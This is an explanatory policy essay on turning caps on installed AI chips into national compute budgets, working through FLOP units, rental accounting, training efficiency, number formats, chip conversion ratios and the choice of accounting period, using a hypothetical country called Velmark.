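# Converting caps on installed AI chips into budgets of FLOP-hours

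## What a chip cap counts and what a compute budget counts

Training and running modern AI models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, nearly all of it done on specialised chips. Governments that worry about what other countries might do with such models have mostly targeted the chips. An installed-chip cap limits how much chip capacity a country may have at any moment, while a compute budget would limit how much computing that country's users may do over a period, such as a year, wherever the chips are. Converting a cap into a budget is mostly multiplication, but it helps to define what each one counts first, because the units are easy to confuse and the two limits don't cover the same chips or people.

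### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. The total amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that policy writers usually use as a reference, has a rated speed of about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s when it works on numbers stored in 16 binary digits, or bits.

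The bit length matters because a chip can trade precision for speed. On 8-bit numbers an H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second. US export officials deal with this through a measure they call total processing performance, or TPP. A law firm's client note, Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), quotes the official formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

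MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the 2 in the TPP formula is needed because each step contains two operations. Halving the bit length while doubling the speed leaves TPP unchanged. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, equates 790 million TPP with 49,901 H100s, or about 15,830 TPP per H100. Dividing that by 16 bits gives 989 trillion operations per second, which is close enough to round to 10^15.

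The drawback of TPP is that converting it to FLOP/s requires choosing a number format. At 16 bits, 790 million TPP is about 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and at 8 bits it is twice that. A budget in FLOP also needs a specified format. All FLOP figures here are for 16 bits.

H100-equivalents measure the capacity of a group of chips as the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. Newer chips count for more than one each. By CSIS's figures, 50,000 H100s match 21,987 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,192 of its GB300s. A cap set in H100-equivalents therefore allows the same number of operations per second whichever chips a country installs. CSIS describes such a cap as shrinking over time, which is true of the number of chips allowed and of the country's capacity relative to the best-equipped developers. The equivalence covers only rated speed. It leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip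 can fetch the numbers it works on, which makes a real difference to how well the chip runs a model.

A chip-hour is one H100-equivalent held for one hour, or about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP at the rated speed. It is the most commercially established of these units. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) told the US Commerce Department that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour and can calculate from the bill the most FLOP a customer could have used. Actual use is lower because real jobs run below the rated speed. Heim and Egan assumed 40% of the rated speed when they estimated the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which US rules of the time began to single out models. At $5 per chip-hour, they put the cost at $350 million or more, which implies about 70 million chip-hours. At the full rated speed, the same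 run would need only 28 million.

A FLOP-hour has to mean the computation done at a speed of one FLOP/s for one hour, or 3,600 FLOP. The term is modelled on the kilowatt-hour, which works as a unit because a kilowatt is already a rate. Read literally, "FLOP-hour" multiplies a total by a length of time, which isn't a meaningful quantity. Mistaking a budget of FLOP-hours for a budget of FLOP gives an error of a factor of 3,600. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP-hours, so a treaty that mistakenly set the budget at 10^26 FLOP-hours would permit 3,600 such runs instead of one.

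### Stocks and flows

A chip cap limits the number of chips installed at a given moment (a stock), while a compute budget limits the computation that builds up over time (a flow).

Suppose a family may own no more than two cars. It can still drive five thousand kilometres a year or fifty thousand, and it can hire a third car for the summer without breaking the rule. If a neighbour borrows one of the family's cars every weekday, that car still counts towards the limit, even though the family isn't driving it. A limit on the kilometres the family drives, in any car, would account for all of this, but it would be much harder to enforce. An inspector can check the first rule by looking at the driveway, while checking the second means reading odometers, including those of hired cars.

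A chip cap limits the size of a cluster but not how long it can run, so the total computation it allows grows with time. Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10^26 FLOP in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s operating at 40% of their rated speed. If one developer had nearly all the country's chips in a single cluster, a cap of about 50,000 H100s would therefore allow one such run in two months, or six in a year.

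### The AI Diffusion Rule as a model of a cap

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, made the most explicit attempt at a country-by-country cap. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could import advanced AI chips more or less freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. All other countries fell into a middle tier, which included India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

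Each middle-tier country received an allocation of 790 million TPP, which CSIS converts to 49,901 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), another law firm's note, explains the choice of unit: chips differ too much in size for a plain count to mean anything. The allocation capped the cumulative installed base for 2025 through 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would get no more until the period ended. Chips that failed, were damaged, disappeared, or were relocated or resold stopped counting, so the country could replace them. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100%.

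The bureau planned to total the TPP it had licensed to each destination, with the help of the purchase orders that applicants had to attach. That total would not have depended on whether anyone had switched the chips on.

The country cap counted only chips that came in through the ordinary licensing route, not every chip in the country. Companies that passed a demanding security review received separate allocations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company, "ABC", whose licensed chips count against its host country's cap until it gains validated status, after which its chips count only against its own allocation. By the end of 2027, one validated company from a middle-tier country could have had about 320,000 H100-equivalents in a single country, more than six times the national cap.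 Small buyers also had a yearly allowance outside the cap.

The bureau never enforced the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, it told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule and announced that it would rescind it. A new rule removed most of the old one from the regulations on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Diffusion Rule serves here only as a model, and it is useful because its drafters had to specify things a proposal can leave vague: a number, a unit, a period, and what happens to a broken chip.

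### The gap that rental opens

The bureau described its own strategy as one that "focuses on the physical locations of model weights and large clusters" (model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model). But chips can be used over a network, so a company in a country that has reached its cap can rent chips abroad and use them from its own offices without adding to its country's count. Heim and Egan had already made this point about China in 2023, when the controls kept the chips out of the country but let companies there rent the same chips through a foreign cloud.

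The Diffusion Rule restricted rental mainly for the largest training runs. Owners in allied countries who imported chips under the licence exemption had to certify that they wouldn't rent customers from outside the allied group enough computing to train a controlled model, meaning one trained with 10^26 operations or more. Below that threshold, a company from a capped country could rent as much computing as it could pay for. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new controls on access through data centres in third countries, which address one part of the problem.

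Rental also distorts the host country's count. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. It expected ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of that, or nearly a fifth. Unless the data centres' owners held validated status, every controlled chip they licensed for ByteDance's use would have counted against Malaysia's cap of 790 million TPP. A Chinese firm's computing would have left Malaysian universities and start-ups less room under the cap, and a count of chips in China would not have included that computing.

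### Who gets charged for a rented hour

A compute budget needs a rule for this, and the premise adopted here is that rented hours count against the renting state, the one whose users consume the computing. The host state, where the chips stand, gets them taken off its account. For any period, a country's use is then

U = D + R − F

where D is all the chip-hours that run on chips inside the country, R is the chip-hours its users rent abroad, and F is the chip-hours that foreigners rent on the country's own chips. D includes the foreigners' hours, which is why F has to come off again. Statisticians work out a country's consumption of steel or electricity in the same way, as production plus imports minus exports. And since every hour that one country rents abroad is an hour that another rents out, R and F cancel over the world as a whole, so national totals add up to the computing that actually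 took place. If hosts and renters both had to count the same hour, the totals would come out too high.

The best argument for the premise is that developers can substitute rented computing for their own. Heim and Egan warned that Chinese developers might send many small computing jobs to foreign clouds to free their chips at home for training. Each rented job would look harmless, and an inspector counting the country's chips would find no change, but the country would have more capacity for the work the cap was meant to restrain. If rented hours count against the renter's budget, moving the small jobs abroad gains nothing.

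It seems right to count an hour of training on rented chips the same as an hour on owned chips, because both leave the customer with the same product. A cloud company can cut a customer off at any point, as Heim and Egan stress, but for training that power lasts only until the job ends. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance to cloud companies describes the usual sequence, in which the run finishes and the weights pass to the customer, who can then copy them anywhere. The difference between renting and owning matters more in a crisis, when a rival's foreign accounts could be frozen. A government whose main fear is what a rival could do then should probably care more about the installed stock, since nobody can easily recall a chip after export.

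The premise also needs a test for assigning users to states, because a Chinese firm can rent chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Diffusion Rule used the location of a company's headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, which is adequate for the examples here. When someone asks a chatbot questions on foreign servers, the company that runs the chatbot is the user of the chips, so the hours count toward its home state's budget.

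### An invented country

A hypothetical country, Velmark, has a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents and has filled it. The figure rounds the Diffusion Rule's allocation, but Velmark's cap is simpler and stricter because it covers every AI chip in the country, whoever owns it. Velmark's chips have a combined rated speed of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s and can supply 50,000 × 24 = 1.2 million chip-hours a day.

The table gives four versions of that day in chip-hours. When Velmark hosts foreign customers, they have 10,000 of its chips, and when it rents chips abroad, its own companies have 20,000 of them.

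| | Run at home (D) | Rented abroad (R) | Rented out (F) | Velmark's use (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rental | 1,200,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,200,000 |
| Hosts only | 1,200,000 | 0 | 240,000 | 960,000 |
| Rents only | 1,200,000 | 480,000 | 0 | 1,680,000 |
| Hosts and rents | 1,200,000 | 480,000 | 240,000 | 1,440,000 |

An inspector who counted Velmark's installed chips would find 50,000 every time, and Velmark complies with its cap throughout. Its use, however, ranges from the equivalent of 40,000 chips running all day to the equivalent of 70,000. These figures overstate actual use because they assume every chip is busy 24 hours a day. Converting them into FLOP at 3.6 × 10^18 per chip-hour would also assume that every job reached the rated speed.

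## Calculating the budget from the cap

Turning a cap into a budget takes five numbers:

budget = chips × rated speed × length of period × occupancy × arithmetic efficiency

The first two factors describe the hardware and follow from the cap. The length of the period is a choice, and the examples here use a year. Occupancy is the share of available hours in which a chip is running a job, and arithmetic efficiency is the share of its rated speed that the job achieves. The European Commission (2025) uses the same product in its guidelines for companies that must estimate the computation behind an AI model, but merges the last two factors into one utilisation percentage. A budget should keep them separate because occupancy depends on demand and on how well an operator schedules jobs, while efficiency depends on the software and the design of the model.

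For Velmark, with every chip busy all year, the steps are:

- 50,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 438 million chip-hours
- 438 million × 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP = 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at rated speed
- 1.6 × 10^27 × 40% = 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% efficiency

The last two results equal 4.4 × 10^23 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP-hours. For comparison, Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), proposes prohibiting models that take more than 10^27 FLOP to train. If Velmark ran a single job on all its chips at 40% efficiency, it would reach that limit after 19 months.

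### Checking the formula against a real training run

The AI developer Reflection AI published enough detail about its Beam model to test the formula. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main stage of training used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Each chip has a rated 16-bit speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so at full speed they would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips averaged 18% of that speed while executing training steps, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the finished model. The rest went to restarts after failures and to work lost when the run returned to its last saved copy. Multiplying the full-speed total by both percentages gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

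The model's design gives a second estimate. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns). Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and the other four calculate how to correct the parameter. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

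The two estimates differ by less than 10%, which is closer than usual. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4.

About 13% of the operations that Beam's chips could have performed in those three weeks went into the finished model. Measured by rated 16-bit speed, the run used 7.3 million chip-hours, or 1.7% of what Velmark's chips could supply in a year.

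### How efficient real training is

The base case uses Heim and Egan's assumption of 40%, and others use similar figures. The Commission's worked examples use 50%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, advises engineers to aim for more than 40%. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

Several recent measurements are at or below the bottom of that range. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes Turkish legal models trained on up to 400 H100s, reports medians of about 19% to 21%. Nvidia's engineers did better in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), but they were benchmarking their own software with the best settings they could find. The table expresses all these results as a share of the chip's rated 16-bit speed.

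| Training job | Chips | Arithmetic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, main stage, average | 6,144 GB300 | 18% |
| Beam, later stage, texts up to 32,000 tokens | GB300 | 13.7% |
| Beam, later stage, texts up to 512,000 tokens | GB300 | 7.7% |
| Mecellem, medians | up to 400 H100 | 18.7–20.7% |
| Megatron Core benchmark, Qwen3-235B | 256 H100 | 32% |
| Megatron Core benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 34% |

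Efficiency is low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Larger models make this worse because they have to be split over more chips. The handbook puts the loss from exchanging data at 10–15% with 64 chips. When different chips hold successive layers of the model, it estimates a further loss of 15–25% from chips waiting for their turn.

The figures for long texts are very low partly because Reflection AI left out the operations that compare each token with the others in the text. These operations made up about 2% of the total in the main stage, but their share grows quickly with text length. In an example from Nvidia's engineers, it was 69% for texts of 64,000 tokens. The chips in Beam's later stages were therefore doing much more arithmetic than the 7.7% figure reflects.

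For a real national fleet, 40% looks optimistic. At 20%, Velmark's chips would perform 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, half the base case.

### Rated hours or operations performed

A treaty could leave out the last factor, arithmetic efficiency, and set the budget in chip-hours at rated speed, which gives 438 million chip-hours. Or it could include that factor and limit the operations that chips actually perform, which gives 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

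Rated hours are much easier to meter than operations. Cloud companies already record them for billing, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the chip-hours and chip type of every job so that outsiders can check how the companies divide their computing. Counting operations from a model's design requires knowing the model's size and the amount of training data, which developers often keep secret.

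Counting operations also requires a separate calculation for each kind of work. After the main stage, Reflection AI trained Beam by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. This took about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks, with roughly four or five chips generating attempts for every chip that trained on them. Calculating the rated hours takes one multiplication, which gives about 16 million chip-hours, more than twice the main stage. To count the operations, an inspector would need figures for generating the attempts, for training on them, and for any second model that judged the results.

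Counters built into the chips could make the performed basis more practical. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate efficiency from the activity of a chip's matrix-multiplication circuits and its clock speed, without changes to users' software. But counters and design-based estimates don't measure quite the same thing. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. Recomputing all of them adds two operations to the usual six, an increase of a third. Counters include this extra work but the standard efficiency figure doesn't, which is why *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) calls that figure less sensitive to recomputation than counters are. The Commission also lets developers leave it out. A treaty on the performed basis would have to specify whether recomputation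 counts.

On the rated basis, developers can do more training within the same budget by making their software more efficient. If Velmark's developers raised their efficiency from 20% to 40%, the same 438 million chip-hours would yield twice as much training. On the performed basis, they would finish sooner and pay less, but their budget would allow no more training. This is a weakness of the rated basis for a treaty meant to limit training, but the possible gain is limited. Going from 20% to the top of the usual range would triple the yield, and efficiency cannot exceed 100%.

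A developer can cheat on either basis by misreporting its chips or hours. On the performed basis, it can also understate its efficiency. Declaring 20% instead of 40% halves the FLOP counted against its budget, and an inspector who checks the chips and hours will find them correct. Even honest estimates can be far off. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, which on Velmark's 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP is 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly two training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

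Erben and colleagues also recommend that regulators measure from the hardware, although their formula keeps the utilisation percentage. For a national budget, it is probably better to drop that percentage from the metering. The treaty would count rated chip-hours, and negotiators would use arithmetic efficiency only to judge how much training a given number of chip-hours allows.

### Number formats

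The rated speed in the formula depends on the number format. Training was long done in 16 bits, but developers now also use 8, and Nvidia has trained large models mostly in 4. Shorter formats evidently reduce quality only slightly. To measure the effect, Nvidia's researchers switched copies of a partly trained model to 16 bits and continued training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the 4-bit model's training error stayed within 0.4% of the 16-bit copies' error on average.

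Shorter number formats also save less time in practice than their rated speeds suggest. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the rated speed, but in the Megatron Core benchmarks it sped up the training of DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s by only 22%. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on consumer graphics cards, found a gain of about 50% for sufficiently large models. The gap is wider at 4 bits. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives the GB300's peak 4-bit speed as three times its 8-bit speed, or about six times its 16-bit speed. But *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a small language model, found 4-bit training only about 20% faster than 16-bit. That training used 4-bit numbers in only some of the matrix multiplications and longer formats elsewhere.

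Some chips gain even less because they have no 4-bit circuits. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a model with 4-bit weights on an older AMD chip, which has to unpack the weights before computing with them.

There are two established ways to count operations in different formats. TPP weights them by bit length, while the Commission counts them equally. Equal counting suits a budget better, because precision has little effect on the quality of the trained model. Erben and colleagues note that a model trained in 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations. Under TPP weighting, a budget of 6.3 × 10^26 performed 16-bit operations would permit 2.5 × 10^27 operations if they were done in 4 bits, so a developer could do four times as much training with a small loss of quality.

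The choice of format matters less on the rated basis. A chip-hour uses the same amount of the budget in any format, so a developer who switches to shorter numbers gains only the actual speed-up, which was 20% to 50% in these measurements. The treaty only has to define every chip's rated speed at 16 bits. Engineers already use a similar convention. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) expresses the speed of 4-bit training as a share of the chip's 16-bit peak, which makes the results comparable but doesn't show how busy the 4-bit circuits were.

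Multiplying a utilization rate by the peak speed for a different number format gives a wrong total, and the error is hard to spot. In Nvidia's benchmark, an H100 training DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits achieved 368 trillion operations per second, which is 37% of its 16-bit peak or 19% of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 19% by the 16-bit peak gives about half the true total. When several jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed of the shortest format, which overstates the total rather than understating it.

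### Mixed chips and changing stocks

Most countries own several kinds of chip, and a budget in H100-equivalents needs a conversion ratio for each. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use. The research organisation Epoch AI already converts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei into H100-equivalents. By its count, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

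The ratio for a given chip depends heavily on the method. For the GB300, three reasonable methods give quite different answers:

| Method | H100s per GB300 | GB300s that fill Velmark's cap |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, as CSIS converts it | 3.8 | 13,192 |
| Rated 16-bit speed | 2.3 | about 22,000 |
| Measured speed when training DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits | 3.4 | about 14,900 |

The TPP figure is the highest because of the GB300's 4-bit speed. Halving the bit length from 8 to 4 triples the speed, so TPP rises by half. CSIS's equivalence between 50,000 H100s and 13,192 GB300s therefore holds for TPP, but at 16 bits the GB300s supply only about 60% as many operations as the H100s.

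The meter for the budget has to use the same ratios as the cap. Suppose Velmark fills its cap with 13,192 GB300s under the TPP ratio, but the meter counts their hours at the 16-bit ratio. Running all year, the chips would register as 263 million chip-hours out of a budget of 438 million. Velmark could use the other 175 million on rented chips, only because the two ratios differ.

None of the three ratios is ideal. The 16-bit ratio comes from public data sheets, but it would undercount GB300s by about a third relative to the work they did in Nvidia's benchmark, giving users a reason to rent them instead of H100s. Measured ratios better reflect the work chips do, but they also depend on the model and on how carefully engineers tuned the software for each chip, and this benchmark compared 1,024 H100s with only 256 GB300s. The best option may be a published schedule of ratios from an agreed set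 of test jobs, fixed for each accounting period.

Even a careful schedule will be imprecise for unusual chip designs. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that companies such as Groq and Cerebras build memory into their chips instead of using separate memory. It also argues that one operation can accomplish more on some designs than on others, so two chips with the same rated speed may do different amounts of work.

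Once the ratios are settled, converting each chip type's hours separately and adding them up is safer than averaging. The Commission allows an average rated speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type, but this average works only if all types run for the same share of the time. For example, suppose 10,000 H100s are busy 40% of the time and 10,000 newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100s, are busy 90% of the time. Converted separately, they do the work of 26,500 H100s running constantly. Using the averages (1.75 H100s per chip and 65% of the time) gives 22,750, which is 14% too low.

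Stocks also change during the year. For this the Commission's method is to calculate each stretch with a constant number of chips and then add the stretches, which amounts to a time-weighted average. Suppose Velmark retires 10,000 H100s at the end of March and replaces them at the start of October:

- January to March: 50,000 × 2,160 hours = 108.0 million chip-hours
- April to September: 40,000 × 4,392 hours = 175.7 million
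- October to December: 50,000 × 2,208 hours = 110.4 million

The total is 394 million chip-hours, equivalent to 44,986 chips for the whole year. An inspector who counted 50,000 chips in December and multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year would overstate the total by 11%.

Whether this should reduce Velmark's budget depends on what the treaty converts. If it converts the chips a country has, the budget falls to 394 million. If it converts the cap, the budget stays at 438 million, and the time-weighting matters only when the cap changes during the year. Converting the cap seems fairer to a country that is replacing broken chips, but it would give a country far below its cap a budget for chips it has never owned.

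### Which hours to count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting the money and computation that go into an AI model. The paper is about a single developer's project, but most of the principles also help with a national account.

The first is to count everything the developer uses, including failed runs and experiments. They warn that narrow definitions give developers a reason to move work into exempt categories. Their example is DeepSeek, which reported a cost of under $6 million for its V3 model without counting the more powerful model that V3 had learned from. Erben and colleagues, however, would leave out discarded experiments because these don't feed directly into the finished model.

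That is a reasonable position for someone using computation to predict what one model can do. A national budget has a different purpose, and the broad rule of counting every hour is also simpler, because nobody has to decide which model an hour belonged to. The count would include the 23% of Beam's training time that went on restarts and lost work.

Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that others have released for free. A national budget does this automatically, because downloading a model uses almost no chip-hours. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that developers aren't punished for doing it. This exemption is harder to justify for a country, because someone would have to judge the purpose of each job, and Erben and colleagues caution that safety techniques can also make models more capable. If negotiators want to protect safety research, they could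 allow for it when they set the budget's size.

Two more principles are to accept reasonable estimates and to require itemised reports that auditors can check. For a national account, each item would give the chip type, number of chips, hours, location and conversion ratio. Estimates would matter most for rented chips whose owner won't disclose the hours. Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and computation, partly because each can reveal errors in the other. Spending can likewise be used to check reported chip-hours. If a Velmark company paid a foreign cloud $100 million at about $5 per chip-hour, it probably used about 20 million chip-hours.

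The last principle is to update the rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Conversion ratios need updating because new chips keep appearing, but changing them during an accounting period would alter budgets that countries had already planned around. Whether to shrink the budget as algorithms improve is a separate decision.

### Choosing the occupancy

Multiplying the cap by all the hours in the year gives a budget too large to be equivalent to the cap, because chips are never busy all the time. If Velmark's chips were busy 60% of the time before the treaty, they supplied 263 million chip-hours a year. A budget of 438 million, which counts every hour, would allow 1.67 times as much.

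Under the cap alone, the idle hours were of little use to Velmark because it could not save them for later. A budget would let it use the same number of hours on chips anywhere. The extra 175 million chip-hours would be enough to rent 20,000 chips for a year, or about 120,000 chips for 60 days, which is more than twice the number it may install. The budget is still an additional restriction, since the cap by itself put no limit on renting, but it would let Velmark use far more chip-hours than it did before.

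Setting the budget at past occupancy would correct for this and give Velmark 263 million chip-hours, but it would also make past differences in chip use permanent. A neighbour with the same cap whose chips were busy 90% of the time would receive 394 million, half as much again, only because it had more work or better scheduling in the reference year. If Velmark later improved its scheduling and kept every chip busy, it would use up its budget after 219 days. A government that expected the treaty could also run pointless jobs during the reference year to claim a bigger budget.

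It seems better to assume the same occupancy for every country. At 80%, for example, a country with the same cap as Velmark would get 350 million chip-hours. The right percentage depends on how busy chips are in practice and on how the treaty counts idle hours against the budget.

A budget of operations performed has the same problem with efficiency. Suppose negotiators assume 40% efficiency and set Velmark's budget at 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but its developers achieve only 20%. They could then use 876 million chip-hours before reaching the limit, twice what the country's own chips can supply.

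### How much each assumption matters

The table below shows the effect of each assumption on Velmark's budget. The two most uncertain factors, occupancy and efficiency, also have the largest effects. The FLOP figure is more than five times higher at full occupancy and 60% efficiency than at 60% occupancy and Beam's average efficiency. Chip-hours vary much less because efficiency and number format don't affect them.

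| Assumption | Million chip-hours | FLOP performed | Compared with base case (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: all hours, 40% efficiency | 438 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.00 |
| Occupancy 80% | 350 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 0.80 |
| Occupancy 60% | 263 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 0.60 |
| Efficiency 18%, as in Beam's main stage | 438 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 0.45 |
| Efficiency 60% | 438 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 1.50 |
| Occupancy 60% and efficiency 18% | 263 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 0.27 |
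| 8-bit training, 22% faster | 438 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 1.22 |
| Cap filled with GB300s by TPP, hours charged by 16-bit speed | 263 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 chips missing from April to September | 394 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 0.90 |

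## Choosing the accounting period

The budgets calculated so far all cover a year. A shorter period would leave the total unchanged, since twelve monthly budgets of 36.5 million chip-hours add up to the same 438 million. But it would change how unevenly Velmark may use its hours, and therefore how large a cluster it may run.

### How the period limits a burst

Suppose the cap is C chips and the budget for an accounting period of length T is C × T. A country that spends the whole budget in a shorter time t can run

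chips = C × T ÷ t

If Velmark used its annual budget in 60 days, it could run 50,000 × 365 ÷ 60, or about 304,000, chips. That is about six times its cap of 50,000, so it would have to rent the other 254,000 abroad. For the remaining ten months, its own chips would have to stand idle or run jobs for foreign customers.

The table applies the rule to bursts of different lengths. The figures in brackets are multiples of the cap.

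| Accounting period | Spent in 7 days | In 30 days | In 60 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2,607,000 (52) | 608,000 (12) | 304,000 (6.1) | 203,000 (4.1) |
| Quarter | 652,000 (13) | 152,000 (3.0) | 76,000 (1.5) | 51,000 (1.0) |
| Month | 217,000 (4.3) | 51,000 (1.0) | 50,000 (1.0) | 50,000 (1.0) |

A burst that outlasts the period draws on several budgets in turn, so the monthly row levels off at the cap. The largest numbers are mostly theoretical, because it is hard to see who would rent out 2.6 million chips for a week. By Epoch AI's count, that would have been about a sixth of the world's stock in January 2026. The figures also depend on the treaty converting every hour of the year. At 80% occupancy, they all fall by a fifth.

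A long accounting period lets companies use more chips when demand is high and fewer when it is low. Suppose Velmark's companies need 40,000 chips for nine months of the year and 80,000 from October to December, when they train new models. Their average need is 50,000 chips, so an annual budget based on a 50,000-chip cap would cover it. Under quarterly budgets, they would have to give up or postpone about 66 million chip-hours of work in the last quarter, even though they had left the same amount unused earlier in the year.

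The shorter the accounting period, the more the budget behaves like the original cap. With hourly accounting, Velmark could never run more than 50,000 chips at once. Because rented chips still count, the budget would limit the total capacity that a country's users could run at any one time.

Long periods also let countries take turns using their combined chips, which monthly budgets would prevent. Six countries with Velmark's cap own 300,000 chips between them. Under annual budgets, each could rent the other five countries' chips for two months of the year and stay within its budget while running a cluster six times as large as it may install.

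### Calendar periods and the New Year problem

Fixed twelve-month periods have a precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The original *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), limited each country's production and consumption of the chemicals in every July-to-June period. The parties later moved to calendar years. UNEP's *Article 2A* covers the transition with a single 18-month period, from July 1991 to December 1992, and a limit of 150% of the 1986 level, which keeps the average rate the same.

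A compute treaty that changed its accounting period would need a bridging period too, but 18 months would be a poor choice because Velmark would receive 657 million chip-hours at once, enough to run 456,000 chips for 60 days. A six-month bridging period with half the annual budget would keep the same average rate but provide only enough chip-hours to run 152,000 chips for 60 days.

Any fixed period has a second weakness at the boundary, because a country can spend one budget just before the reset and the next just after it. Velmark could do this around New Year:

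- 2 to 31 December: 608,333 chips × 720 hours = 438 million chip-hours, all of the old year's budget
- 1 to 30 January: 608,333 chips × 720 hours = 438 million chip-hours, all of the new year's budget

It would have run about 608,000 chips, twelve times its cap, for 60 days without exceeding either budget. That is enough compute for about a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP at 40% efficiency.

No country would go without computing for eleven months on either side to achieve this, but a milder version is plausible. If Velmark ran 25,000 chips throughout both years, it would have half of each budget left and could run another 304,000 chips for the same 60 days. Shorter periods reduce the problem in proportion. Two quarterly budgets allow 152,000 chips over 60 days, and two monthly ones allow about 51,000.

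The boundaries between accounting periods were tolerable under the Montreal Protocol, because a tonne of ozone-depleting chemicals does much the same damage in December as in January. With computing, concentrating use in a short time is part of the risk, since a large cluster can finish a training run that would take a small one years.

Supercomputing centres, which give research groups budgets of processor-hours, have seen demand rise shortly before budgets reset. MARCC, a research computing centre in Maryland, reported that groups with hours left over tried to use large amounts just before the quarter ended, while groups that had used up theirs early had to wait, even if the machine stood idle. In *Allocation Results and Administration*, the Australian centre Pawsey describes excess demand and long delays at the end of the calendar year. Pawsey therefore splits annual awards into equal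 quarters, so a project with a million units gets 250,000 each quarter.

### Rolling windows

Under a rolling window, which has no reset date, Velmark could use no more than 438 million chip-hours in any 365 consecutive days. If it used them all in December, it would have none left on 1 January. Hours would become available again only from the following December, as the days of heavy use dropped out of the window. Velmark could run at most 304,000 chips for 60 days, whichever dates it chose.

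This halves the worst case but leaves the sixfold concentration that any annual budget permits. Preventing that concentration requires either a shorter period or a separate limit on burst rental.

A window that moves forward daily requires more records than a calendar account. The calendar account needs only three figures at the end of the year: hours run at home, hours rented abroad and hours rented out. The moving window needs the same three figures for each of the last 365 days, or 1,095 in all, each correctly dated. Corrections are also more work, because if a foreign cloud revises its bill for one day in November, the change affects all 365 windows that include that day.

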